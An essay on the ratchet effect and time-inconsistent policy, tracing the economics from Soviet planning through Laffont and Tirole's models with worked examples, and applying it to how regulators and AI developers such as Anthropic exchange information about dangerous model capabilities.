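# Time inconsistency and the ratchet effect in regulating AI developers

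## Rule-makers, firms and private information

In regulation, the ratchet effect occurs when a firm holds back effort or information because good results lead to harder requirements later. It arises in repeated dealings when the party setting the terms cannot commit to future ones. Economists first described it among Soviet factory managers, who had reason not to beat their production targets, and later found the same incentive in regulated utilities and in workshops that pay by the piece. Developers of advanced AI models are in a similar position. They usually learn what their models can do before anyone else does, and what they report may shape the rules they will have to follow.

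In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, described thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the model had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

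Publication gave defenders a warning and a head start, and it showed customers what the next generation of models would offer. But officials read such announcements too. By June, according to Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, governments were giving up their hands-off approach to AI, and President Trump had ordered the screening of new models before release. Anthropic might have faced the same response if it had stayed silent, since a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, raised the same fears. Still, the next developer to find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model will know what happened after this announcement, and it may consider publishing less, or later.

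### A game in two periods

In a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, one side sets terms and the other then responds. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model AI regulation this way in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard, and the companies that build and adapt the technology then decide what to do. The ratchet effect needs a second round. In the first period, the regulator sets a rule, and the developer, which knows its own model, decides how much to do and how much to reveal. The regulator looks at the result, revises its opinion of the developer and sets a rule for the second period, and the developer responds again.

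The outcome depends on whether the regulator can commit, that is, bind itself now to a future rule even if it will later prefer another. A regulator that can commit announces both rules at the start, including any way the second will depend on what it learns, and keeps to them. Without commitment, it waits until the second period and then picks whatever rule looks best given what it has learned.

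A leader can gain by giving up freedom of choice, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) explain in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. A planner who can commit can announce the plan it would have followed anyway, and the firm will respond as it would have anyway. The planner therefore does at least as well as before, and it can also choose other plans, some of which may be better. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove more generally that, in games between two players, the payoffs a committed leader can expect are, taken as a set, at least as high as those from the game without a leader.

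This holds for a leader who can commit to anything. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) studied leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions. If the sets are separate ranges, such as ten to twenty inspections a year, the leader's payoff falls between the payoffs from full commitment and no commitment. Otherwise, the leader can do worse than with no commitment. Governments can usually commit to only some parts of their future policy, so they cannot count on gaining from every partial promise.

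### Types, rents and what a regulator can learn

Economists use the word "type" for a fact about the firm that the firm knows and the regulator does not. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), the type is the firm's efficiency. A government pays a firm to carry out a project and sees what the project cost, but not how hard the managers worked to keep the cost down. An efficient firm can always match the costs of a less efficient one with less effort. To keep the less efficient firm in business, the government has to offer terms on which that firm can survive, and the efficient firm makes a profit on the same terms. This profit, which the firm keeps because the regulator does not know its type, is called its information rent. A regulator that knew the type would set terms that left the firm only just willing to take part, and the rent would be zero.

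Whether the regulator learns a firm's type depends on how the firms behave. In a separating outcome, different types act differently and so reveal themselves, as when the efficient firm delivers at low cost and the inefficient firm at high cost. In a pooling outcome, they act alike and the regulator can't tell them apart. Freixas and colleagues also found intermediate cases where an able firm sometimes reveals itself and sometimes hides.

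A firm that expects to deal with the regulator only once loses nothing by revealing its type, meaning how efficient it is. If there is a second period, a firm that has shown itself to be efficient can expect to lose its whole rent in that period. Laffont and Tirole proved that without commitment, no first-period terms will get every type to reveal itself. The same problem arises outside government. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive, and Freixas and colleagues mention the efficient typist who is soon given too much to type.

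### The regulator's problem and the firm's response

A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the idea its standard form. Time inconsistency is a problem for the regulator, and the ratchet effect is how firms respond when they anticipate it.

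Suppose that a developer finds its new model to be unusually good at hacking. Publishing the test results would earn it $3 million in sales to companies that want to defend their systems. Strict safeguards next year would cost it $5 million, and light safeguards $1 million. The regulator believes that such models are rare, so it will require only light safeguards from a developer that reports nothing. If it learned of the hacking ability, its best choice would be to require strict safeguards. In this example of the ratchet effect, the developer stays silent, giving up $3 million in sales to avoid $4 million in extra safeguard costs.

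Now suppose the regulator promises in advance that safeguards for anyone who publishes will cost no more than $3 million. The promise is worth making because the developer breaks even by publishing, which is better than losing $1 million, and the public gets a warning and stronger safeguards than if the developer had kept quiet. But the promise is time-inconsistent. Once the results are out, the developer cannot take them back, and the regulator would prefer the $5 million safeguards. A developer that foresees this will ignore the promise and keep quiet, so the regulator ends up with light safeguards and no information.

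The two problems can occur separately. A regulator may be unable to keep its promises even when firms have nothing to hide. And a trusting developer would publish its results and be worse off for it, without any ratchet effect. Developers may also have reasons to look as capable as possible. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with the worker in a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, who tries to prove that he is efficient because a competitive market pays for past performance. AI developers have reasons both to conceal and to show what they can do, because customers and investors pay for the same abilities that worry regulators. How much a developer conceals will depend on which audience matters more to it, and on whether it can show its results to one without the other finding out.

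### Tightening and relenting

A regulator can break its word in two ways, and Kydland and Prescott give an example of each. In the first, a government may break its promise to a firm that has already done what the government wanted. Their example is patents, which promise inventors exclusive rights for a number of years so that they will spend money on research. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could use it. The best policy is then to withdraw the protection, but inventors who expected this would invent less.

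Their other example is a flood plain. The government does not want houses built there and says it will not pay for dams and levees. People build anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing, and it does. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the same reasoning to compensation for flood victims. After a flood, helping the victims is the right thing to do. The public knows this from experience, so it has little reason to believe a promise of no bailouts.

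An AI regulator may promise lenient treatment to developers that report dangerous abilities, then tighten the rules after reading the reports. It may also threaten to ban models without adequate safeguards, then relent because hospitals and banks have come to depend on the models and a ban would hurt them. Firms that fear tighter rules hide what they know, while firms that expect the regulator to relent spend too little on safeguards and may also hurry to win customers whom the regulator will not want to harm. A developer would like the regulator to keep its promise of leniency but not carry out its threat of a ban. The difficulty for a legislator is that both reversals depend on officials' freedom to change their decisions, so a power to grant exemptions can easily come with a power to add demands.

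Regulators sometimes tighten rules after learning something from a third party, so tightening does not always penalise a firm for candour. In June 2026, the White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after hearing about a way to bypass one model's safeguards. According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, the news came from Amazon.

Neither kind of broken promise requires bad faith or short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account, but nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of their choices affected earlier behavior. Laffont and Tirole give a simpler reason why governments cannot commit, which is that "the current administration cannot bind future ones". They add that a contract can hardly cover new technologies that nobody can describe in advance, which applies especially to AI. Freixas and colleagues point to the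 cost of drawing up long-term plans and to the new information a planner may get from other sources in the meantime.

If the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model could commit, it would offer the same terms in both periods, in effect promising not to use what it had learned. This would remove the ratchet effect but leave some money with efficient firms. Such a promise is harder to defend in AI, because promising to ignore evidence of a dangerous ability would put other people at risk, and few developers would believe it. Narrower promises, such as those about penalties or how soon a new duty takes effect, are easier to defend.

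### Another meaning of "ratchet"

In writing about government, "ratchet" also commonly means the one-way growth of the state, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that public spending rises in a crisis and does not fall back to its old level afterwards. The historian Robert Higgs extended the idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) to the large bureaucracies that governments set up for wars and economic emergencies and then find hard to dismantle. Someone who says that emergency AI rules will "ratchet up" usually means it in this sense.

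In the economics of incentives, the ratchet effect concerns what firms hide, and it can occur even when rules can be loosened. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator gives easier terms to a firm it believes to be inefficient, so an efficient firm wants to look inefficient. This hiding and a tendency for rules only to get stricter can still reinforce each other. If a rule made in alarm is likely to stay in force for decades, a developer has more to lose from a disclosure that might prompt it.

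### What an AI developer knows

A developer's most important private information is the results of its own capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and especially whether it has abilities that could cause serious harm. Laffont and Tirole's firm knows its type from the start, whereas an AI developer has to discover its model's abilities by testing, and even tests can miss some of them, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". A developer that fears stricter rules can therefore leave some tests undone so that it has no results to hide, an option Laffont and Tirole's firm lacks.

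Developers also know which models exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot find out on their own what systems a company uses internally, what they can do or how they are used. A power to demand documents is of limited help, because an agency cannot send a demand to a company if it does not know that the law covers it. The interval between training and release can be long. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that in November Amodei also disclosed a delay in training.

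The burden of safeguards is even harder for an outsider to judge. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Anthropic had held back models because its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were not yet good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It also expected the safeguards for Mythos-class models to affect the legitimate work of security professionals, and planned a way for them to apply for access. Only the developer sees most of these burdens, and it has a reason to overstate them because a regulator that thinks safeguards are burdensome may ask for fewer. A developer that finds a less burdensome safeguard is in the position of the efficient firm, and may prefer not to disclose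 it.

Outside evaluators can narrow the information gap between regulators and AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include evaluators working inside the companies with "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun to admit some voluntarily. Regulators still mostly depend on what companies choose or are required to tell them. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, California's law on advanced AI lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. The law is meant to produce evidence for future policy, so a developer that complies today helps shape its own later obligations.

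## Soviet production targets and time-inconsistent policy, 1957–1980

Soviet factory managers also influenced their own future targets, because planners based each year's production target on the factory's output the year before. A manager who beat the target earned a larger bonus that year but could expect a higher target the next, so managers had an incentive to beat it by only a little.

The economist Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés to describe how managers coped. As *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform* (1989) recounts, Berliner's managers of the 1930s and 1940s hoarded plant capacity, labour and stocks. They preferred products that were easy to make over those that customers needed, and they "stormed", or rushed production, at the end of each plan period to meet their quotas. Rising targets were only part of the reason.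 Supplies were chronically short, so a manager would have hoarded materials even if the target had never changed. Interviews can show which of these practices were common, but not how much output the country lost because of them.

Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic, reported in 1964 that Soviet factories that worked badly often got low targets, while the more efficient ones carried a greater burden. He quoted the head of planning at one firm, who saw no reason to "go in for charity" and tell the higher authorities what the plant could produce. Cliff was hostile to the Soviet system, but Liberman (1962), a reformer inside the country, made a similar complaint. In *Improve Economic Management and Planning*, Liberman argued that over-detailed plans and constant bargaining over them were stifling Soviet industry. He wanted the state to set a stable standard of profitability for each branch and to tie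 bonuses to profits. Under a stable standard, a factory that did well could have kept the benefit.

### The bonus reform of 1971

Martin Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), separated two problems with production targets. The manager has a reason to understate what the factory can do before planners set the target, and then to hold output down afterward so that the next target will be lower. If the target is too hard, the manager may even be tempted to miss it badly.

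Planners could have avoided both problems by abolishing targets and paying a fixed rate for whatever a factory produced. According to Weitzman, they kept targets because they needed to know in advance roughly what each factory would produce, since one factory's output was another's raw material. A shortage of such a good could be disastrous, and an unexpected surplus was nearly worthless.

In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus scheme that dealt with the first problem. Planners proposed a target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory could then choose a different target, and its planned bonus rose or fell by β for each unit it added or removed. At the end of the year, the factory gained α for each unit produced above its chosen target and lost γ for each unit below it. If α is smaller than β, and β is smaller than γ, a manager who knows how much the factory can produce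 gets the largest bonus by choosing exactly that amount as the target.

Suppose that the planners propose 100 units and a bonus of 1,000 roubles, that α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13 roubles, and that the factory can produce 120 units. A manager who chooses a target of 120 and meets it receives 1,200 roubles. A manager who chooses a target of either 100 or 140 and produces 120 receives only 1,140. When output is uncertain, the manager chooses a target that the factory has a probability of (γ − β)/(γ − α) of reaching, which is one half in this example.

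This calculation covers a single year; for simplicity, Weitzman left out the effect on later targets. He concluded that the reform had eased the second problem without ending it. Planners were supposed to fix the targets and bonus rates for a whole five-year plan, so a good year would not lead to harder terms until the next plan. But the instructions had vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted bonus schemes to even out payments between enterprises. A manager who expected such adjustments still had a reason to hold back.

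### The value of an extra unit of output

Weitzman (1980), *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, first issued as an MIT working paper in 1979, addresses the second problem. In its model, an enterprise weighs a higher reward today against harder targets later. The model covers many periods and includes random events, but a version without random events is enough to show how much of the bonus is left after subtracting the effect of harder targets.

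Let b be the bonus for each unit above the target, and let r be the manager's discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value in the manager's eyes. Planners revise the target by a fixed rule, adding a fraction λ of the amount by which output exceeded it:

next target = this target + λ × (this year's output − this target)

Now suppose that the factory produces one extra unit this year and leaves its later output unchanged. It earns b at once. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the factory bλ in lost bonus. The following year, the target is higher by λ(1 − λ), because the factory exceeded the previous target by less than it otherwise would have and planners therefore added less. In the year after that, the target is higher by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. The present value of all these losses is:

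bλ/(1 + r) + bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + bλ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 + r), so the series adds up to bλ/(r + λ). If we subtract this from b, the extra unit is worth:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ)

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, only a sixth of the bonus is left. If the bonus is 100 roubles, the factory loses 50 roubles the next year, and the loss halves each year after that. The present value of these losses is about 83 roubles. The manager will therefore produce an extra unit only if the effort and other costs of making it are less than about 17 roubles, even though the official bonus is 100.

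Without discounting, the later increases in the target add up to exactly one unit, so the factory pays back the whole bonus and gains only by getting the money early. A patient manager therefore has the weakest incentive, while one who expects to change jobs soon can ignore most of the cost. Half of the bonus would remain if the discount rate r were 0.5, or if r stayed at 0.1 and λ were cut to 0.1.

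The formula assumes that the bonus rises evenly with output. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues examined a manager who also receives a fixed sum for reaching the target. They used this case to reconsider the conventional view that managers produce less than they can. The fixed sum gives the manager a strong reason to reach the target but no further reason to pass it, which would fit the storming that Berliner's émigrés described.

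### A planner that follows a formula

The planner in this model follows a fixed rule, applying the same λ every year whatever the factory does, and the manager knows this in advance. The planner therefore breaks no promise, and the factory holds back only because the rule penalises good results. The planner could restore the full incentive by multiplying the bonus by six, as long as it kept λ at 0.5.

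Freixas and colleagues objected that planners in practice seldom commit to a procedure for revising targets, which matters for explaining observed ratchet effects. Laffont and Tirole list Weitzman's paper among studies of "nonoptimal mechanisms", meaning payment schemes that need not be the best available to the planner. Setting λ to zero would remove the ratchet effect, but the planner would then learn nothing from experience. According to Freixas and colleagues, Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the revision procedures in the new Soviet scheme generally do better than fixed targets.

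*Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect* (Hwang, 2018) suggests where λ might come from. In its model, a superior starts with a rough estimate of what a subordinate should produce and corrects it after seeing the first period's output. The weight on the new result is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² measures the superior's initial uncertainty and σ² measures the random variation in output. If the two are equal, the weight is one half, the same as λ in the example above. The less the superior knows at the start, the more the next target depends on the subordinate's performance and the stronger the ratchet effect becomes. A regulator of a new technology starts out knowing little, so by this reasoning firms would have the most to fear from the first results they showed it.

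### Choosing the best policy afresh

Kydland and Prescott studied a policymaker who chooses which policy to follow. Many economists in the 1970s wanted to manage the economy with optimal control theory, a mathematical method for choosing the best action at each moment given the current state of a system. The method works for a rocket, whose motion today does not depend on what its controllers will do tomorrow, but people decide what to build or how much to invest partly based on the policies they expect.

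Their proof needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of firms and households, and S a measure of social welfare on which everyone agrees. The first decision, x₁, depends on the current policy and on the policy that people expect next. When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past, and a government that chooses afresh will adjust π₂ until a further change would bring no benefit:

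∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

The first term is the direct effect of the policy on welfare, and the second is its effect through what people do in that period. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would include a third term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁))

This is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier, multiplied by the effect of that earlier behaviour on welfare. The two governments choose the same policy only if this product is zero. Otherwise, the government that does what is best at each moment gets a worse result overall. Kydland and Prescott call its policy "consistent", which can be confusing because the optimal policy is the time-inconsistent one.

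Kydland and Prescott give patents as an example, illustrated here with invented figures. A firm can develop a drug for $10 million. With a patent, the firm would earn $15 million from it and patients would gain $10 million. Without one, patients would gain $30 million and the firm would earn nothing. Once the drug exists, withdrawing the patent raises the total benefit from $25 million to $30 million. But a firm that expects this won't develop the drug, and the benefit will be zero. Keeping the patent yields $15 million after the cost of development. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose abolishing protection for existing inventions. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost of monopoly to consumers.

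A government tightens its policy when it withdraws a patent and relents when it protects the houses on the flood plain. A law against building on the plain would work better than the threat to build no levees, because enforcing the law would not require the government to let existing houses flood.

Kydland and Prescott's brief remarks on oil come closer to the ratchet effect. In the 1970s, some people proposed taxing away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, arguing correctly that the tax could not change investments already made. But companies that expect such a tax, or price controls, will invest less in new sources of oil, and Kydland and Prescott suspected that this was already happening. As with patents, the government would be tightening its terms after the companies had succeeded. But the companies respond by investing less and have no need to hide how productive they are.

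### Inflation and repeated correction

The example that most influenced economists was inflation. Kydland and Prescott assumed that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + k × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here k is a positive constant. If people expect stable prices, the government can reduce unemployment with a little inflation. People understand this temptation, so they come to expect inflation, and the government has to produce that much to keep unemployment from rising. Inflation settles at the level where the government no longer gains by adding to it. Unemployment is then the same as it would have been with stable prices, but inflation is higher.

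They also simulated a government that used a tax credit to steady business investment. The government estimates how firms respond to the credit and adopts the policy it calculates to be best. Firms change their behaviour because they expect the new policy to continue, so the government re-estimates their response and revises the credit. In one simulation, the first two rounds improved performance, but it deteriorated after the third. The process settled on a policy that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone, by about as much as if the variables were on average 10 percent off target. In another, each revision caused larger swings than the last and the process never settled. The simulations show that a government can make things worse by repeatedly correcting its policy, even when each correction looks right on the latest evidence. Because the economy was invented, the results don't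 show how often real governments do this badly.

### Rules and discretion

Economists use "discretion" for a government's freedom to choose whatever policy looks best at the time, and "rules" for limits it accepts in advance. Milton Friedman had already argued for rules on the grounds that governments did not know how large the effects of their policies would be or when they would arrive. Fischer (1988) explains the obvious objection: discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a government with discretion could adopt any good policy that a rule prescribed. Kydland and Prescott showed that this objection fails when people's behaviour depends on what they expect. The public knows that a government with discretion can choose low inflation and later abandon it.

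Kydland and Prescott's argument does not depend on bad government. In their model, time inconsistency arises even if all households are identical. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this result was, since citizens' complaints are easy to explain when there are conflicts of interest or a greedy ruler.

A rule can prescribe different actions in different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed distinguishes this kind of rule from one that allows no flood relief at all. A rule that varies with circumstances can allow for foreseeable changes, but it is harder for the public to check. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggested that Congress might legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. They would also have made rules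 slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. But a government that can decide for itself what counts as an emergency keeps much of its discretion.

They also suggested that a majority of workers might choose constitutional limits on its own power to seize the wealth of capitalists. People who felt sure of keeping their wealth would save more, and the additional capital would raise wages.

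Neither Weitzman nor Kydland and Prescott described a planner who draws inferences from a firm's behaviour. Weitzman's manager thinks ahead, but the planner only applies a formula. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker reasons too, but firms and households know no more about the economy than the government does, so their behaviour gives it no hidden information. A planner who knows that firms have private information must work out whether low output comes from an unproductive factory or a productive one that is holding back. Freixas and colleagues built their 1983 model around this problem.

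## Why firms conceal their ability when a regulator cannot commit: models from 1983 on

In a model by Freixas and colleagues, issued as a report in 1983 and published in a journal in 1985, a planner deals with one firm for two periods. Only the firm knows whether it is productive or unproductive. The planner sees how much the firm produces but not its production costs.

In each period the planner offers a linear bonus scheme, with a fixed sum plus a bonus for every unit the firm produces. The fixed sum can be negative, in which case it works like a production target, because the firm earns nothing until its bonuses have covered it. After the first period, the planner uses the firm's output and Bayes' rule to revise its estimate of the probability that the firm is unproductive. It then offers whatever scheme looks best for the second period, whereas Weitzman's planner followed a fixed formula.

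### Why doubt is worth money to a productive firm

In an invented example, each unit is worth $15 to society, and every dollar paid to the firm costs society $1.50 because taxes do some economic damage. The planner will then pay at most $10 for a unit. Producing y units costs an unproductive firm y²/2 dollars and a productive firm y²/4 dollars. Each firm produces until one more unit would cost it more than the bonus, so with a bonus of b dollars per unit, the unproductive firm makes b units and the productive firm makes 2b.

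If the planner knew which firm it faced, it would set the bonus at $10 and take back the firm's whole profit through the fixed sum. Because it does not know, it sets the fixed sum so that an unproductive firm just breaks even, which leaves a productive one an information rent of b²/2.

A higher bonus raises both firms' output but leaves the productive firm a larger rent. If the planner thinks the two types are equally likely, its best bonus in a single period is $9, and the productive firm's rent is $40.50. If the planner is almost sure that the firm is unproductive, it expects to pay the rent only rarely, so it raises the bonus to nearly $10 and the rent grows to nearly $50. Freixas and colleagues proved that the rent always rises with the planner's belief that the firm is unproductive.

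### Buying information with a higher bonus

To hide its ability, the productive firm has to produce exactly what an unproductive firm would. With a bonus of $9, that means 9 units instead of 18. Any other output would reveal its ability, so it has no reason to choose an amount between the two. The unproductive firm gains nothing by hiding, because it makes no profit in the second period whatever the planner believes.

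Hiding costs the productive firm b²/4 in the first period. In return, it keeps a rent in the second. Freixas and colleagues showed that each first-period scheme leads to a single continuation equilibrium, meaning mutually best behaviour by the firm and the planner once the scheme is in place. It takes one of three forms:

- If hiding costs less than the rent the firm would keep when the planner had learned nothing, the productive firm always hides, and the outcome is pooling.
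- If hiding costs more than the rent the firm would keep when the planner was certain that it was unproductive, the productive firm always reveals itself, and the outcome is separating.
- In between, the productive firm hides some of the time.

Suppose the second period counts for 45 percent as much as the first. With a bonus of $9, hiding costs $20.25. The later rent is worth $18.23 today if the planner has learned nothing and $22.50 if the planner is certain that the firm is unproductive, so this is an intermediate case. The productive firm hides about 24 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, an output of 9 units then comes from an unproductive firm with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24), or about 81 percent. With that belief, the planner offers a second-period bonus of $9.49 and leaves a rent of $45. That rent is worth $20.25 today, which equals the cost of hiding, so the firm is willing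 to either hide or reveal.

The planner can do better by offering a bonus of $9.49 in the first period. Hiding then costs $22.50, and the productive firm always reveals itself. Total welfare over the two periods rises from about $146.50 to about $151.60, even though $9.49 would be too high if there were only one period. Freixas and colleagues proved that the best first-period bonus is never below the one-period optimum, as long as a higher bonus always makes hiding more expensive. That condition holds in this example but not for every cost function.

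Information costs more when the future matters more. If the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, the planner must pay a bonus of about $13.40 to get a productive firm to always reveal its ability, well above the $10 that a unit is worth to the planner. The planner does better by paying about $12.50 and accepting that a productive firm will still hide its ability about 40 percent of the time.

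The planner can also offer first-period terms so demanding that an unproductive firm would shut down. A productive firm could then hide its ability only by producing nothing, which would be costly. Freixas and colleagues found that eliminating such "lame ducks" can be the best policy over two periods even when a planner with a single period would want both types to operate.

### Observed costs and unobserved effort

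With only two types, a productive firm has to imitate one that may be very different from itself. Laffont and Tirole allowed for a continuum of types, so that every firm has neighbours almost exactly like it. The firm carries out a project in each period at a cost of

c = β − e

where β is its type and e is its managers' effort. A low β means an efficient firm. The regulator pays the cost, plus a sum that can depend on the cost. It cannot tell whether a cost of 4 comes from a β of 5 and an effort of 1, or from a β of 4.5 and an effort of 0.5.

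Suppose effort e costs the managers e²/2. A regulator that knew β would want an effort of 1, because any more would cost more than it saved. It would pay 0.5 to cover the effort, leaving the firm no rent. A regulator that does not know β gets less effort from every type except the most efficient, because lower effort from less efficient firms reduces the rents of more efficient ones. If all types in the range are equally likely and each dollar paid costs society $1.50, as before, the most efficient firm exerts an effort of 1 and a firm whose β is 0.3 higher exerts 0.9. Over a single period, this contract gets every type to reveal its β.

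*Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms* (Baron, 1991) explains why a regulator that can commit does best to repeat this contract and ignore what it has learned. The firm knows its costs for both periods at the start, so the regulator faces the same trade-off between efficiency and rents in each period. In one example, a regulator holds a telephone company's price at 50 percent above marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. After the first period, the regulator knows the marginal cost exactly and could cut the price to that level, but a company that expected the cut would have misrepresented its costs in the first period.

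The conclusion depends on the firm's type persisting from one period to the next. If the firm's costs in one period did not help predict its costs in the next, a good result today would not lead to harder terms tomorrow. Laffont and Tirole checked the case in which β changes slightly between periods and found that the regulator still does better without full separation.

### Why some firms always pretend

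Laffont and Tirole prove by contradiction that, without commitment, no first-period scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself. They suppose that such a scheme exists, so the regulator knows each firm's β at the start of the second period and leaves the firm no rent. They then examine what a firm could gain by copying one with a nearby β.

Let G be the rate at which a firm's first-period profit changes as it imitates slightly less efficient firms. If s(β) is the payment to type β and c(β) its cost, then

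G = s′(β) + e × c′(β)

because the extra payment changes at the rate s′ and each unit of higher cost saves e in effort. A firm could also imitate a slightly more efficient neighbour, which would change its first-period profit at the rate −G. The regulator would then demand too much in the second period, but the firm could quit and earn zero, which is what an honest firm earns anyway. So it will refrain from this only if G is at least zero.

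A firm that imitates a less efficient neighbour earns a rent in the second period, because the regulator sets a cost that the neighbour could reach with an effort of 1 and the more efficient firm can reach with less. If the discount factor is 0.9, a dollar in the second period is worth 90 cents today, so the rent is worth 0.9 for each unit of β by which the firm understates its efficiency. The firm will refrain from imitating only if G is −0.9 or less. But G must also be at least zero, so the supposed scheme cannot exist.

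A fixed-price contract shows how much a firm can gain by concealing its ability. In the first period, the firm receives a set price and keeps whatever it does not spend, so its optimal effort is 1. Suppose it poses as a firm whose β is 0.1 higher by cutting its effort to 0.9, which raises its costs by 0.1. It loses 0.1 in money but saves 0.095 in the cost of effort, so its net loss is 0.005. In the second period, the regulator pays it 0.5 for reaching a cost that takes an effort of only 0.9. That effort costs the firm 0.405, so it keeps 0.095, which is worth 0.0855 today, about 17 times the first-period loss.

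| How much less efficient the firm pretends to be | Loss in the first period | Gain in the second, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0090 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0855 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A firm loses almost nothing by pretending to be slightly less efficient than it is, because it starts from the effort level that is best for it, and small departures from that level do little harm. The loss grows with the square of the pretence, while the gain is at first nearly proportional to it. Pretending stops being profitable only when the firm has to pose as one that is about 0.95 less efficient. A planner can therefore sometimes separate two very different types of firm, but not a continuum of types.

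### Taking a generous contract and quitting

The regulator might try to pay the efficient firm to be honest. Suppose there are only two types, 0.1 apart, and the first contract is again a fixed price. The efficient firm gains 0.0855 by posing as the weak one and loses 0.005, so a reward of 0.0805 for delivering at the lower cost would be just enough to keep it honest.

But the weak firm can also deliver at the lower cost, by raising its effort to 1.1. Doing so would lose it 0.005 without the reward, but with the reward it gains 0.0755. The regulator now believes that the firm is efficient and offers second-period terms on which the weak firm would lose money, so the firm quits. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run".

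To stop both kinds of imitation, the regulator must set the two cost levels further apart, so that the weak firm cannot reach the lower one without extreme effort. In this example, the gap between the levels, multiplied by the 0.1 difference in the firms' efficiency, must be at least 0.0855. The gap must therefore be at least 0.855, more than eight times the difference in efficiency.

Laffont and Tirole proved a similar result for a continuum of types that sort into groups, where every firm in a group delivers at the same cost. The cost levels of any two groups must differ by at least δ/α, where δ is the discount factor and α measures how quickly additional effort becomes more burdensome. If the burden of effort e is e²/2, then α is 1, and with δ = 0.9 the minimum gap is 0.9. The gap grows with δ because a firm that puts more weight on the future gives up more by revealing its type.

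### One cost target for nearly everyone

The minimum gap makes separation especially wasteful when the regulator is only slightly uncertain. Suppose all possible types lie within 0.1 of each other. If two of them deliver at costs 0.9 apart, their efforts must differ by at least 0.8, so at least one effort is 0.4 or more from the best level of 1, which wastes at least 0.08. A single cost target in the middle of the range would keep every firm's effort within 0.05 of the best level and waste at most 0.00125 per firm.

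Laffont and Tirole showed that, when the range of types is small, the regulator must either have nearly all firms deliver at the same cost or use a more complicated arrangement in which firms far apart in the range choose the same cost. They could not prove that a single cost target is always best, but in practice a regulator would probably prefer one, since the alternatives require firms of many types to switch back and forth between the same cost levels.

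The regulator learns nothing from setting a single target, but firms do not necessarily work less. Efficient firms reach the target easily, while the least efficient have to work very hard, some of them harder than they would if the regulator knew their type. Laffont and Tirole found that when the cost of effort rises with the square of effort and all types are equally likely, average effort in the first period is the same as under commitment, but it is badly distributed among firms. Someone who looked only at an industry's average performance could therefore miss the ratchet effect.

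### A promise of fair treatment

The impossibility result assumes a regulator that can promise nothing and a firm that can leave at any time. In 1987, the economists David Baron and David Besanko studied a middle case they called "fairness". The regulator may use everything it learns, but it must let the firm earn a fair return given the costs it has revealed, and in exchange the firm agrees to stay.

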